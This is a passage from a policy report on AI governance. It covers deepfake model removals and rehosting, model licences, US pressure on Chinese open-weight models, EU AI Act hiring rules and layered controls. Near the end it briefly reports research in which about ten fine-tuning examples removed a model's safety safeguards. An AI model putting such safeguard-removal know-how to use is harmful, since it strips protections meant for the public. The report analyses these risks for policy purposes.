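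A payment company can act faster than a legislature, and a platform that can't take payments has little choice but to comply. But the resulting rule was broader than most lawmakers would have written. It covered harmless portraits of politicians as well as non-consensual pornography, and users had no official decision to challenge.

### What reappeared elsewhere

Civitai gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their files before deleting them. Users had already started an archiving effort on the chat service Discord, and they reposted more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the 34,000 models that *Deepfakes on Demand* counted. The share that survived must be higher, because this figure covers only one website and excludes copies on people's own computers.

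Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 image models on eight platforms whose uploaders advertised them for harmful purposes. They count a purpose as harmful if at least one major platform prohibits or restricts it. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images and 38% were for copying protected characters or other intellectual property. Many of the models would therefore be legal in many countries.

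A third of these models were on CivArchive, a site that indexes models from other platforms and has no published content policy. Civitai had deleted 997 of the harmful models on CivArchive (12%), but they were still available. The share of all Civitai's deleted models that remain available is unknown because nobody has published the total number of deletions.

CivArchive hosted 62% of the harmful models in the sample that date from April 2025, and nearly four-fifths of those arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stricter rules influenced developers' choice of platform. A bulk archiving effort seems a likelier explanation, since everything they found on CivArchive was a copy from another site. New harmful models continued to appear on Civitai at almost the same rate, with 451 in April and 446 in May.

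For about a quarter of its harmful models, CivArchive links to copies on Hugging Face, another American platform. Only 424 accounts had uploaded those files, so Hugging Face could disable part of the archive by acting against those accounts. However, four-fifths of the folders that held the files had a blank description or none, which makes them hard to notice for a platform that relies heavily on users' reports.

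Wang and colleagues propose that platforms share hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, so that each platform could recognise files another has removed. A careful uploader could avoid detection, because the slightest change to a file gives it a new hash. But many uploaders are not careful. For example, two of the folders on Hugging Face contained the same 9,982 files.

These studies count files, and none measures whether people made fewer abusive images after the ban. Fewer visitors may now find the models, even if dedicated users kept everything they wanted.

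Nvidia may soon decide which models Hugging Face removes. It confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the platform for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Nvidia earns more when people run more models on its chips, so it has a reason to keep models easy to download. But it also needs US government permission for many of its chip exports, so it might find an informal government request to remove a model harder to refuse than an independent Hugging Face would.

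### Cloud companies as a second gate

Many image models run on ordinary hardware, but the largest language models are too big for a home computer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Beam, an American open-weight model that Reflection AI released in October 2026, has 501 billion weights. At one byte per weight, it takes up about 501 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least seven to hold the model, or four if it is compressed to half a byte per weight. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it.

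Cloud companies can easily stop offering a model in their own catalogues, which would affect the many customers who use models over the network and never download them. Wang and colleagues found that one service, Runware, offered 3,928 of the harmful image models this way. If Runware dropped them, its customers would have to find another service or run the models themselves.

A customer who rents chips and uploads the model's weights is much harder to stop. Eight H100s are about 1% of the computing power that triggers the American licence requirement for Chinese use of foreign data centres, so checks designed to catch large training runs would miss a rental that small. The provider also can't normally see which model the customer is running. Controls on cloud companies therefore limit convenient access more than they limit access by people with some technical skill.

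### What model licences forbid

A developer can also try to control its model through the licence. Traditional open-source licences let people use software for any purpose, but many model licences restrict who may use the model, what they may do with it or where they may be based.

Open Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL), which Hugging Face has promoted, restrict how models may be used. Under the version that Gorwa and Veale describe, users lose their rights if they apply the model to purposes such as predicting who will commit crimes, predicting people's health to price insurance, or creating realistic depictions of people or events without disclosing that they are synthetic. The share of Hugging Face's models under such licences rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to nearly 10% four months later.

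Meta's licences for its Llama models add commercial conditions. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) reports that they include an acceptable use policy and a requirement to credit Meta. The Llama 2 licence also barred people from using the model to improve other models, and ended if they sued Meta for copyright infringement over Llama. The Llama 4 licence requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for separate permission. Its use policy does not grant individuals and companies based in the European Union rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Europeans may still use other companies' products that contain these models.

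Large, identifiable companies have good reason to obey a model's licence terms. In July 2025 the developer Stability AI changed its policy to forbid sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) reports that the site withdrew Stability's core models from its image generator a day before the change took effect. Stability has little practical ability to enforce the same policy against an unknown person who runs its model at home.

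Vague licence terms can also give platforms a pretext for censorship. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice, citing a licence that prohibited using the underlying software for "religious and political activities". It first concealed who had requested the removal, then later said the rights holder had. Gorwa and Veale couldn't establish whether the Chinese government was behind the request. They expect platforms that accept custom licences to regularly have to judge whether someone has breached one, even when its wording is loose and informal.

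### How often restrictions disappear

Licence terms often get lost when people build on a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced about 7,000 popular models from Hugging Face into more than 136,000 software projects. They checked that each project's code called the model, then compared the licences. They judged that 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a project violated the model's terms. Only 0.4% of the links from models with special machine-learning licences led to a project with the same type of licence.

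The 35.5% violation rate depends heavily on how one reads these licences. Under the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were written for ordinary software, the rate for the same data is only 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues hold that a project using a model with a machine-learning licence must pass on the model's terms, even if the project's own code has a different licence. Without the violations that involve machine-learning licences, the rate falls to about 5%.

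Their reading probably overstates the problem. Most projects fetch the model's weights from Hugging Face, where the original licence is still displayed, rather than including a copy. A missing notice also doesn't mean that anyone has used the model for a forbidden purpose. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that the projects could fix 86% of the violations by choosing a different licence.

Evidence from modified models is more worrying because these models do contain the original developer's work. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) tracked licences from original models to modified versions across about two million models on Hugging Face. When people modified Google's Gemma models and changed the licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences without Gemma's restrictions on use. The paper infers that developers want openness more than they fear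 being sued.

### Who could sue

Normally, only the developer can enforce a licence. It could sue a user for breach of contract if the user accepted the terms, which is easier to prove when the platform required users to click "agree" before downloading. It would also have to identify the user. To win damages, it would have to show what it had lost, which is difficult for a model it gave away.

The developer's position is weaker still when someone relabels a modified model with an MIT licence. People who download that copy have never agreed to the original restrictions, so the developer may have no contract to enforce against them. It could claim copyright infringement instead, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which a computer produces automatically. The developer could still pursue the person who changed the licence, if it can find them.

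People harmed by a use that a licence forbids generally can't sue under the licence because they aren't parties to it. A woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic image would have to rely on privacy law or a law against such images. She could also report the model to the platform, and Hugging Face's rules let it remove anything that violates a licence. But Gorwa and Veale point out that a platform can't make developers enforce their own licences. Unless a developer with money and a motive goes to court, a licence mainly influences people who already want to comply.

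### American pressure on Chinese models

Since 2025, US officials have considered ways to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models without banning them. The Commerce Department drafted rules in summer 2025, but advisers who favoured lighter regulation blocked them. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and White House staff changes strengthened supporters of restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which cites Axios. The options included sanctions, security warnings, and an executive order that would make American companies liable for Chinese models they host.

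Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI companies by their spending, predicted that officials would rely on uncertainty. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. He also thought officials should avoid frightening the largest cloud companies, because doing so would push start-ups to less reputable hosts. OpenAI competes with the Chinese developers and would gain if they lost customers, but the mechanism he describes is plausible.

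Suppose a Chinese model saves a bank $1 million a year, but replacing it at short notice would cost $20 million. If the bank sees a 10% chance each year that the government will force it to switch, the expected cost is $2 million a year, and the bank is better off avoiding the model even though no rule forbids it. A start-up that could switch for $50,000 would face an expected cost of only $5,000 a year at the same risk, and would probably keep using the model.

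Making hosts liable would push them to remove too much. In 2020 GitHub took down a tool for downloading YouTube videos after the American record industry complained, then restored it once lawyers advised that the complaint was weak. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight such claims. A small platform with no such budget would be more likely to remove a disputed Chinese model permanently.

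The measures under discussion differ a good deal in whom they would affect.

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Chinese developers to the Entity List | Restricts what companies may supply to them, but doesn't by itself forbid using published weights | Not done by mid-October 2026 |
| Liability for American hosts | Makes platforms and cloud companies answer for Chinese models | An option in press reports |
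| China FIREWALL Act | Bars federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them | Introduced in the House on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bars the Defense Department from using models linked to ten named Chinese companies, among others | Bill not yet passed in early December 2026 |

The two procurement measures would affect more than the government's own computers. An American company that builds its product on a Chinese model could lose its federal customers, and might find it simpler to drop the model than to maintain two versions of the product. CTB and Zhou Zhou expect a chilling effect on companies that serve agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries.

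Section 1651 also covers models "substantially derived" from Chinese ones, for example by further training, compression or distillation. That would stop a contractor from evading the rule by renaming a Chinese model, but contractors would need to know what their model was derived from. If people who modify models often change the licence, some probably omit the origin too.

Opponents of restrictions have had some success. Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association campaigned for open-weight models during the summer, after some officials suggested restricting Chinese ones in retaliation for distillation. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says that campaign is part of the reason the government's voluntary review of new models leaves out open-weight ones. By mid-October Washington had imposed no general ban on the commercial use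 of Chinese models.

### Whether a ban on weights can be enforced

The usual argument against banning an open-weight model is that nobody can enforce the ban. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says that people around the world share new weights within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants the government to be able to ban any model that fails a safety review. He replies to Peng that most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. He argues that a banned model would still circulate illegally, but most companies and ordinary users wouldn't use it. He compares such a ban to laws against guns and child pornography, which governments enforce even though some people break them.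 He accepts that foreign hosts and users are a real problem and hopes that cooperation with China could address it.

The evidence from Civitai partly supports each of them. Thousands of its banned models were soon available again, as Peng would expect. But many copies were on Hugging Face, so a ban binding every American platform would have removed the most convenient host. A company with auditors and insurers would almost certainly obey such a ban, since it could hardly run an illegal model for years without an employee noticing.

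MacCarthy is less convincing on determined attackers. They could download a model from a foreign platform, such as China's ModelScope, or get it directly from someone who has a copy. Running the model takes a handful of chips, which they could rent under an ordinary business account. A ban would give them some extra work, but a group already planning a serious crime would probably do it.

He also argues that open-weight models should get the same safety testing as closed ones, even though users can remove their safeguards, sometimes in minutes. Closed models have this weakness too, he says, because customers can remove safety features by training them further. But a closed model's provider can detect this and cut the customer off, whereas an open-weight model's developer can't. A useful review would therefore have to test what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards.

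The best time to enforce a ban is before a model's weights are public. Meta planned to release the weights of its model Muse Spark 1.2, and an American law could have made it wait for a test result while it held the only copies. The United States has no such power over Moonshot, which can publish its weights in China before American officials have seen them. A ban on publication would therefore restrict American developers most, although much of the pressure for restrictions is about Chinese developers.

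### The encryption cases

A ban on publishing weights would also face a free-speech challenge under the US First Amendment. The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when the government classed strong encryption software as a munition. People needed a government licence to post it online, because foreigners could download it.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one in his favour. It held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected expression. It also found that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication, because officials had too much discretion and applicants had too little recourse to the courts. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before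 the court could do so, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

Other courts were more cautious. In 1996 a judge upheld the government's refusal to let the engineer Philip Karn freely export a disk of encryption code, although he could export a book with the same code printed in it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected but added that the government may consider what the code does. Under its test, the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule would directly reduce that harm.

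Weights are harder to defend as expression than source code is. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read 500 billion numbers that way. The ruling for Bernstein didn't extend to the machine-readable form of a program, which weights resemble more closely. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and modify them, and a court might regard this as part of scientific exchange.

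Even if weights count as speech, the government could probably restrict a model that testing had shown to be seriously dangerous, if the developer got a prompt decision and could appeal to a court. A ban on a model already available abroad would be harder to defend, because the government would have to show that removing the American copies reduces the danger. Procurement rules largely avoid the problem, since an agency that declines to buy software built on a Chinese model doesn't stop anyone else from publishing the model.

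## Rules for high-risk uses

A company that has lawfully obtained a model may still face rules on how it uses the model. The EU's AI Act allows certain high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, only if the companies that make and use the software meet a long list of duties. Most of these uses don't need official approval, so the duties add work and legal risk more than delay. The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

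Suppose a small German company sells employers a program that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters a ranked list. The program uses a general-purpose model that the company rents from a larger developer.

### Which hiring software counts as high-risk

Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses, and one entry covers software "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons". In its published examples, the European Commission rejects an argument the maker might make, that its program only advises because a recruiter makes the final decision. Recruiters may be free to override the scores, but they still rely on them as a primary input.

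Software on the list can be exempt from most of the duties if it does only a narrow procedural task or otherwise doesn't materially influence the decision. Software that builds profiles of people can't be exempt. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

| Software | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | Yes | The ranking shapes the shortlist |
| Scores applicants' answers in an online test | Yes | The scores decide who gets an interview |
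| Targets job adverts at selected social media users | Yes | It affects who learns about the job |
| Sorts CVs into a searchable database | No | It does a narrow task |
| Schedules interviews | No | It only handles logistics |
| Helps a candidate rewrite a CV | No | The candidate controls it, not the employer |

The maker therefore has a reason to drop the ranking and sell a searchable database of CVs instead. That would free it from nearly all of the duties, though recruiters would lose the feature they were paying for. The maker would still have to record why it considered the program exempt and register it in an EU database.

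Employers could also go back to cruder methods, such as a spreadsheet that filters candidates by years of experience. A lawyer interviewed in Jackson Lewis' *Five Steps For Amended EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) says such a spreadsheet isn't AI under the act. It may be no fairer than the program it replaces, since it marks down anyone who took time off to raise children.

### What the maker and the employer must do

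According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, Articles 8 to 27 of the act set out the duties for high-risk systems, and later articles cover registration and monitoring. Most of these duties fall on the system's maker.

| Step | Who does it | What it involves for the ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Maker | Find out how the program could harm applicants, reduce those risks, and repeat this for as long as the product is in use |
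| Data quality | Maker | Check that the training and test data suit the purpose, represent likely applicants and don't build in bias |
| Documentation | Maker | Write a technical file and instructions, and make the program keep logs |
| Human oversight | Maker and employer | The maker lets recruiters understand and override the ranking, and the employer assigns trained people to do so |
| Conformity assessment | Maker | Check the program against the act and sign a declaration that it complies |
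| Registration | Maker | Enter the program in the EU database before selling it |
| Monitoring after sale | Maker and employer | The employer watches for problems, and the maker collects the results, fixes faults and reports serious incidents |

The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the program. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency will supervise most of these rules, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company. The article mentions fines of up to 7%, but that maximum applies to practices the act bans.

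To check whether the program marks down disabled applicants or ethnic minorities, the maker needs to know which applicants belong to those groups, and EU data-protection law gives that information special protection. The EU lets makers use it to check for bias if artificial or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

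The maker also can't inspect the data used to train the model it rents, but it can test the finished program, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Such a test may reveal a bias without showing where in the supply chain it came from.

Human oversight is probably the easiest duty to meet only on paper. If 500 people apply for a job, a recruiter who spends two minutes on each CV needs nearly 17 hours. Employers buy ranking software to avoid that work, so most recruiters will read only the top of the list. The recruiter's power to override the ranking therefore does little to protect applicants at the bottom.

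The maker of a hiring program does its own assessment before the program goes on sale, so a careless company can rush the assessment and hope that no regulator asks to see its file. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can need an outside assessor.

### What compliance costs

Nobody can yet measure what these duties cost, because they don't apply until December 2027. The best-known estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the act, and they differ mainly in what they count.

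The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a maker €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance, which together come to 5% to 9% of the system's value. It also estimated that the user would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, gave much higher figures for one item, the quality management system. This is a company's set of written procedures for controlling design, testing and complaints. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

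The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, argued on this basis that a firm with €10 million in turnover could face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS researchers replied that many companies already have such a system and that most AI products would not be high-risk. Both points are fair, but neither reduces the cost for a small company whose only product ranks job applicants. At the highest setup cost, that company would pay €330,000 for one product, while a large supplier could spread the same amount over 20 products at €16,500 each.

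The Omnibus should narrow that difference. The act originally let only businesses with fewer than ten staff set up a simplified quality management system, but the European Union has now extended this to all small and medium-sized companies. The 2021 figures therefore probably overstate what the German company would pay, though it is unclear by how much.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring software were due to start. The European Union said it delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the act. Starting on time could have raised costs significantly.

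A maker without a standard has to guess how much testing is enough, pay lawyers to check the guess, and perhaps redo the work once the standard is published. Lawmakers had allowed two years between the act's entry into force and the start of these duties. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, so the timetable was optimistic.

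The European Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and published only a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, this delay helped the Omnibus pass quickly. More than 110 European businesses had joined the lobbying for a two-year pause. The Omnibus delayed the rules for hiring software by 16 months and those for AI built into regulated products by one year, to 2 August 2028.

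The first standard has since appeared. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that it covers quality management systems, and that officials will presume a company following it has met that part of the act. Standards like this largely determine how much work a duty involves, but the organisations that write them are not public authorities. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the organisations' work more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

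A maker that has lawfully sold one copy of its program by the time the duties begin can also keep selling the same version without meeting the new requirements. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. Makers therefore have a reason to release products before December 2027 and to put off major improvements afterwards, including some that would make the ranking fairer.

### Colorado's retreat

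Colorado passed the first comprehensive AI law of any US state in 2024, but the law never took effect. It would have required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions such as hiring. Lawmakers tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and its start date moved from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that replaced the law.

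The new law, SB 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about people, requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). It drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), although ordinary employment law still forbids discrimination.

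The German company's program would probably fall under the Colorado law too, because its ranking influences who gets a job. The company would have much less to do before selling it there. According to Proskauer, an American employer would need to work out which notices, records and reviews the law requires. The EU delayed its duties but kept nearly all of them, whereas Colorado removed the duty that would have required the most work from a maker.

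### Medical devices and approval before sale

Medical software faces a stricter system. In the United States, a company that wants to sell a program that detects strokes in brain scans generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It usually has to show that the program is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the company's answers. For the riskiest devices, the company normally has to supply clinical evidence and pay a standard fee of more than $500,000.

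The FDA had authorised over 1,000 AI-enabled devices by 2025, so prior approval is compatible with a large market. Prior approval suits medical devices better than hiring software in one respect, because doctors can eventually find out whether a patient had a stroke, while an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. An agency asked to approve hiring software would therefore have much weaker evidence.

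In the EU, many medical devices need a certificate from an independent assessor called a notified body, which will also check any high-risk AI in the device. The EU has let notified bodies that already assess such products do the AI checks for 18 months, until late January 2028. The AI duties for medical devices start in August 2028, after this permission ends. If too few assessors have full approval under the AI Act by then, device makers could have to wait for an assessor, a delay that makers of hiring software would avoid.

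### Whether the cost reaches model developers

Duties on hiring software could slow the development of the underlying models by reducing developers' expected earnings, but the effect on a leading developer is probably tiny. Suppose Europe provides 20% of its revenue, a tenth of that comes from high-risk uses, and the rules halve that tenth. Its total revenue then falls by 1%. If it cuts its computing budget by the same proportion, the delay formula gives a little over two days. These figures are invented, but even a loss ten times as large would cause a delay of less than a month.

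The effect is much larger for a company that sells only hiring software. Such a company may leave the European market or never enter it, and investors may prefer a start-up that automates something else, such as invoices. The rules then change what people build with models but do little to slow the development of models.

Developers may also launch products later in Europe than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but made Europeans wait until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator had raised questions. A developer that launches late loses some sales, but it has already trained the model. The high-risk duties can't have caused past delays, since they have never applied.

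Contracts affect the developer more directly. In Jackson Lewis' discussion, lawyers advise employers to renegotiate contracts with software suppliers. The German company would then need the developer whose model it rents to make promises, such as to disclose known biases and give warning before the model changes. The AI Act also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information they will provide.

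A small company can't do much if a large developer offers only its standard terms, and the developer could also forbid customers to use its model for hiring. Banks and large employers have more bargaining power. Their demands are more likely to make developers offer stable versions and keep better records than to make them train models more slowly.

### What happened to apps after the GDPR

The best evidence on how such duties affect new products comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Every quarter, they checked which apps were still available and estimated each app's usage from the number of ratings it had received.

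Until late 2017, about 100,000 apps disappeared from the store each quarter. In the quarter when the GDPR took effect, 600,000 disappeared. Over the surrounding year, the store lost 1.4 million apps, 1.1 million more than usual. Most had few users, and together they accounted for only about 3% of usage.

The number of new apps fell by 47%, though the standard error leaves a range from roughly 30% to 60%. The researchers often discovered an app some months after its release, which would have made them undercount new apps in recent quarters. They corrected for this by comparing groups of apps at the same age.

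The apps that were never released probably included many that people would have liked. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers could have predicted which apps would succeed, they would have dropped mainly the failures. From this, Janßen and colleagues calculate that the GDPR would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting the value of better privacy.

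The study has no good control group. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of those from six other countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to the law's worldwide reach. Any other cause that drove out apps everywhere would produce the same pattern, and Google was removing hundreds of thousands of apps a year for breaking its policies.

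Other results do point to the GDPR. Of the apps that asked for access to sensitive information, 30% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 16% of the rest. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies don't apply. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the effect. The GDPR probably caused a large part of the decline, but the 47% is better read as an upper estimate of its effect.

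The GDPR also seems to have partly achieved its purpose. The share of new apps that asked for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, though it had already been falling.

These results apply better to small makers of hiring software than to the developers of large models. An app that one person wrote in a few weeks may not earn enough to pay for a lawyer, while OpenAI can pay for hundreds. The GDPR also cut many apps' revenue by limiting targeted advertising. The high-risk duties don't do that, but they require more work for each product than the GDPR required of most app developers.

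The effects should also differ in timing. The GDPR applied to existing apps from its first day, which explains the sudden wave of withdrawals. The AI Act does not apply to existing products until their makers redesign them, so few are likely to be withdrawn in December 2027. A fall in new products afterwards is more likely, perhaps following a rush to release them before the deadline.

### The case for regulating uses

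People who favour regulating uses rather than technology argue that harm depends on what someone does with a model. The same model can write birthday cards and reject job applicants. A restriction on the model burdens both uses, whereas the AI Act's hiring duties burden only the one that can keep someone from getting a job. Such duties also cover a small model that ranks applicants badly, which a compute threshold would miss.

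Regulators can also draw on existing expertise. Labour inspectors and courts have dealt with discrimination in hiring for decades, and medical regulators know how to judge a diagnostic test. Regulators only need to check how well a model does a particular job, rather than predict what it might be able to do.

But these rules don't address harm that occurs before anyone puts a model to a regulated use. For example, duties on hiring or medical software would not apply if thieves stole a dangerous model's weights or if its developer lost control of it during internal testing.

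The rules also depend on users being willing to obey them. A group planning a cyberattack is already willing to break the law, so it won't file a risk assessment before using a model. Ordinary employers can break the rules without attracting attention. If a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five, the employer may take on all the duties of a maker under the AI Act, perhaps without realising it. The rejected applicants would have no way of knowing that a chatbot was used, and the regulator would probably find out only if a colleague complained.

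## How controls at several stages work together

If actors have to pass four controls in a row, and each control stops half of those who reach it, about 6% get through all four (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2). In general, if the controls stop shares s₁, s₂ and so on of those who reach them, the share that passes them all is (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …. This is the usual argument for combining several weak controls instead of looking for one strong one.

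The multiplication is valid only if the controls fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much independence matters for technical safeguards on AI systems. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and do so independently, they all fail together once in ten billion times. But if the same conditions defeat all ten, the risk is still one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard. Likewise, four supply-chain controls that all stop the same half of the actors still let the other half through.

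Government controls probably fall somewhere in between, because some people are better than others at getting past any obstacle. Suppose half of those who want something forbidden are determined and well funded and pass each control 90% of the time, while the other half pass each one 10% of the time. One control stops half of them all. Four in a row let through about 33%, nearly all of them from the determined half, compared with 6% if everyone had a 50% chance of passing each control.

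The American chip rules share a weakness of this kind. Chip sellers, foundries and data centres must all find out where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, so a front company that fools one may fool all three. A political decision can also remove several controls at once. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the national caps on chips and the control on model weights lapsed together.

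Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails for different reasons from the others over a more reliable one that fails when the others do. The same reasoning applies to chip controls. If an ownership check stops half of all front companies, a second ownership check may stop none of the rest. A location check that catches only a fifth of the remaining companies would reduce the share that gets through from 50% to 40%.

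The total delay from several controls depends on whether a developer can apply for the approvals at the same time. Three approvals that take two months each will take six months if the developer must get them one after another, but two months if it can apply for all three at once.

### Controls on alternative routes

When people can choose between routes, the easiest one largely determines how much friction they face. Suppose three routes to the same chips stop 90%, 50% and 10% of the people who try them. People who can try only one will pick the third, and 90% of them will succeed. If they can try all three and the outcomes are independent, more than 95% will get through. Making the first route harder would barely change these success rates.

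National Law Review describes three ways a Chinese company could get the computing power of advanced chips before November 2026. It could rent chips abroad, have them diverted through a third country, or have its own design made at a foreign foundry. BIS tightened controls on all three in a single rule, which makes sense because limiting only one would have pushed companies towards the others.

| Controls | Relation | Reason |
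|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and chip rental | Alternative | Either can supply the computing power for training |
| Chip limits and duties on large training runs | Successive | The developer needs chips before it can train |
| Training duties and permission to offer a hosted model | Successive | The same developer trains the model and then releases it |
| Limits on hosted models and on open-weight models | Alternative | A user who loses one can often switch to the other |
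| Rules for hosting platforms in different countries | Alternative | One available copy is enough |
| Controls on models and rules for high-risk uses | Successive | A company has to obtain a model before it can use it to rank job applicants |

Someone who downloads a finished model skips the controls on chips, renting and training, because another developer has already passed or evaded them.

When people can get a model or computing power by several routes, the easiest route determines how much friction they face only if it can supply all of them. A website can supply any number of copies of a model, so removing the model from one site may change little while another still offers it. Chips are scarce, and Chinese companies have used several routes at once to get computing power. By ChinaTalk's estimate, chips rented abroad provided about 36% of their computing power at the end of 2025. If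 they lost all of those chips and couldn't replace them, their total would fall from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to 1.8 million, even if the other routes stayed open.

### Three actors

The table compares a large American laboratory, a Chinese developer of frontier models, and a small group that wants to adapt an open-weight model for a crime such as a cyberattack.

| Stage | Large American laboratory | Chinese developer | Small criminal group |
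|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | Hardly affected, since it can buy chips at home | Needs a licence for advanced chips, and officials presume denial for the best ones | Not affected |
| Rented computing power | Not affected | Limited to about 750 H100s at each foreign data centre without a licence | Not affected, since it needs only a few chips |
| Large training runs | Must publish safety documents and report incidents | May have duties where it offers its models abroad | Not affected |
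| Hosted models | Government review is voluntary, but officials have forced a withdrawal | Must pass a security assessment in China | Can avoid hosted models |
| Downloadable models | Affected only if it publishes weights | May lose American customers | Has to find a copy |
| High-risk uses | Affected mainly through its customers' contracts | Affected mainly through its customers' contracts | Will ignore the rules |

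The American laboratory faces successive controls, but most of them require paperwork that it can do while it trains the model. Its total delay therefore comes mostly from the one control that can take a product offline. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, far longer than filing a disclosure statement would delay the laboratory.

Most of the friction for the Chinese developer comes before training. According to the delay formula, losing 36% of its computing power would set an average developer back a little over three months. Moonshot, which relies more on rented chips, expects a much longer delay.

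The small group avoids nearly all of these controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which as few as ten training examples were enough to undo a model's safeguards, for less than $0.20. The researchers did this to a closed model through OpenAI's customisation service, and the method also worked on an open-weight model. Gomes also points out that under EU guidelines, people who modify a model have duties only if the change is significant, and changes this small don't qualify.

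Controls on chips can still delay the small group indirectly, because it has to wait for somebody else to train and publish a model. The leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Keeping a hosted model from the group might therefore delay it by less than a year. If chip controls delay Moonshot's next open-weight model by six months, the group may have to wait six months longer, unless another developer publishes an equally good model first.

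According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond that of closed models, and how well any safeguards on them will eventually work.

### Where restricted activity goes

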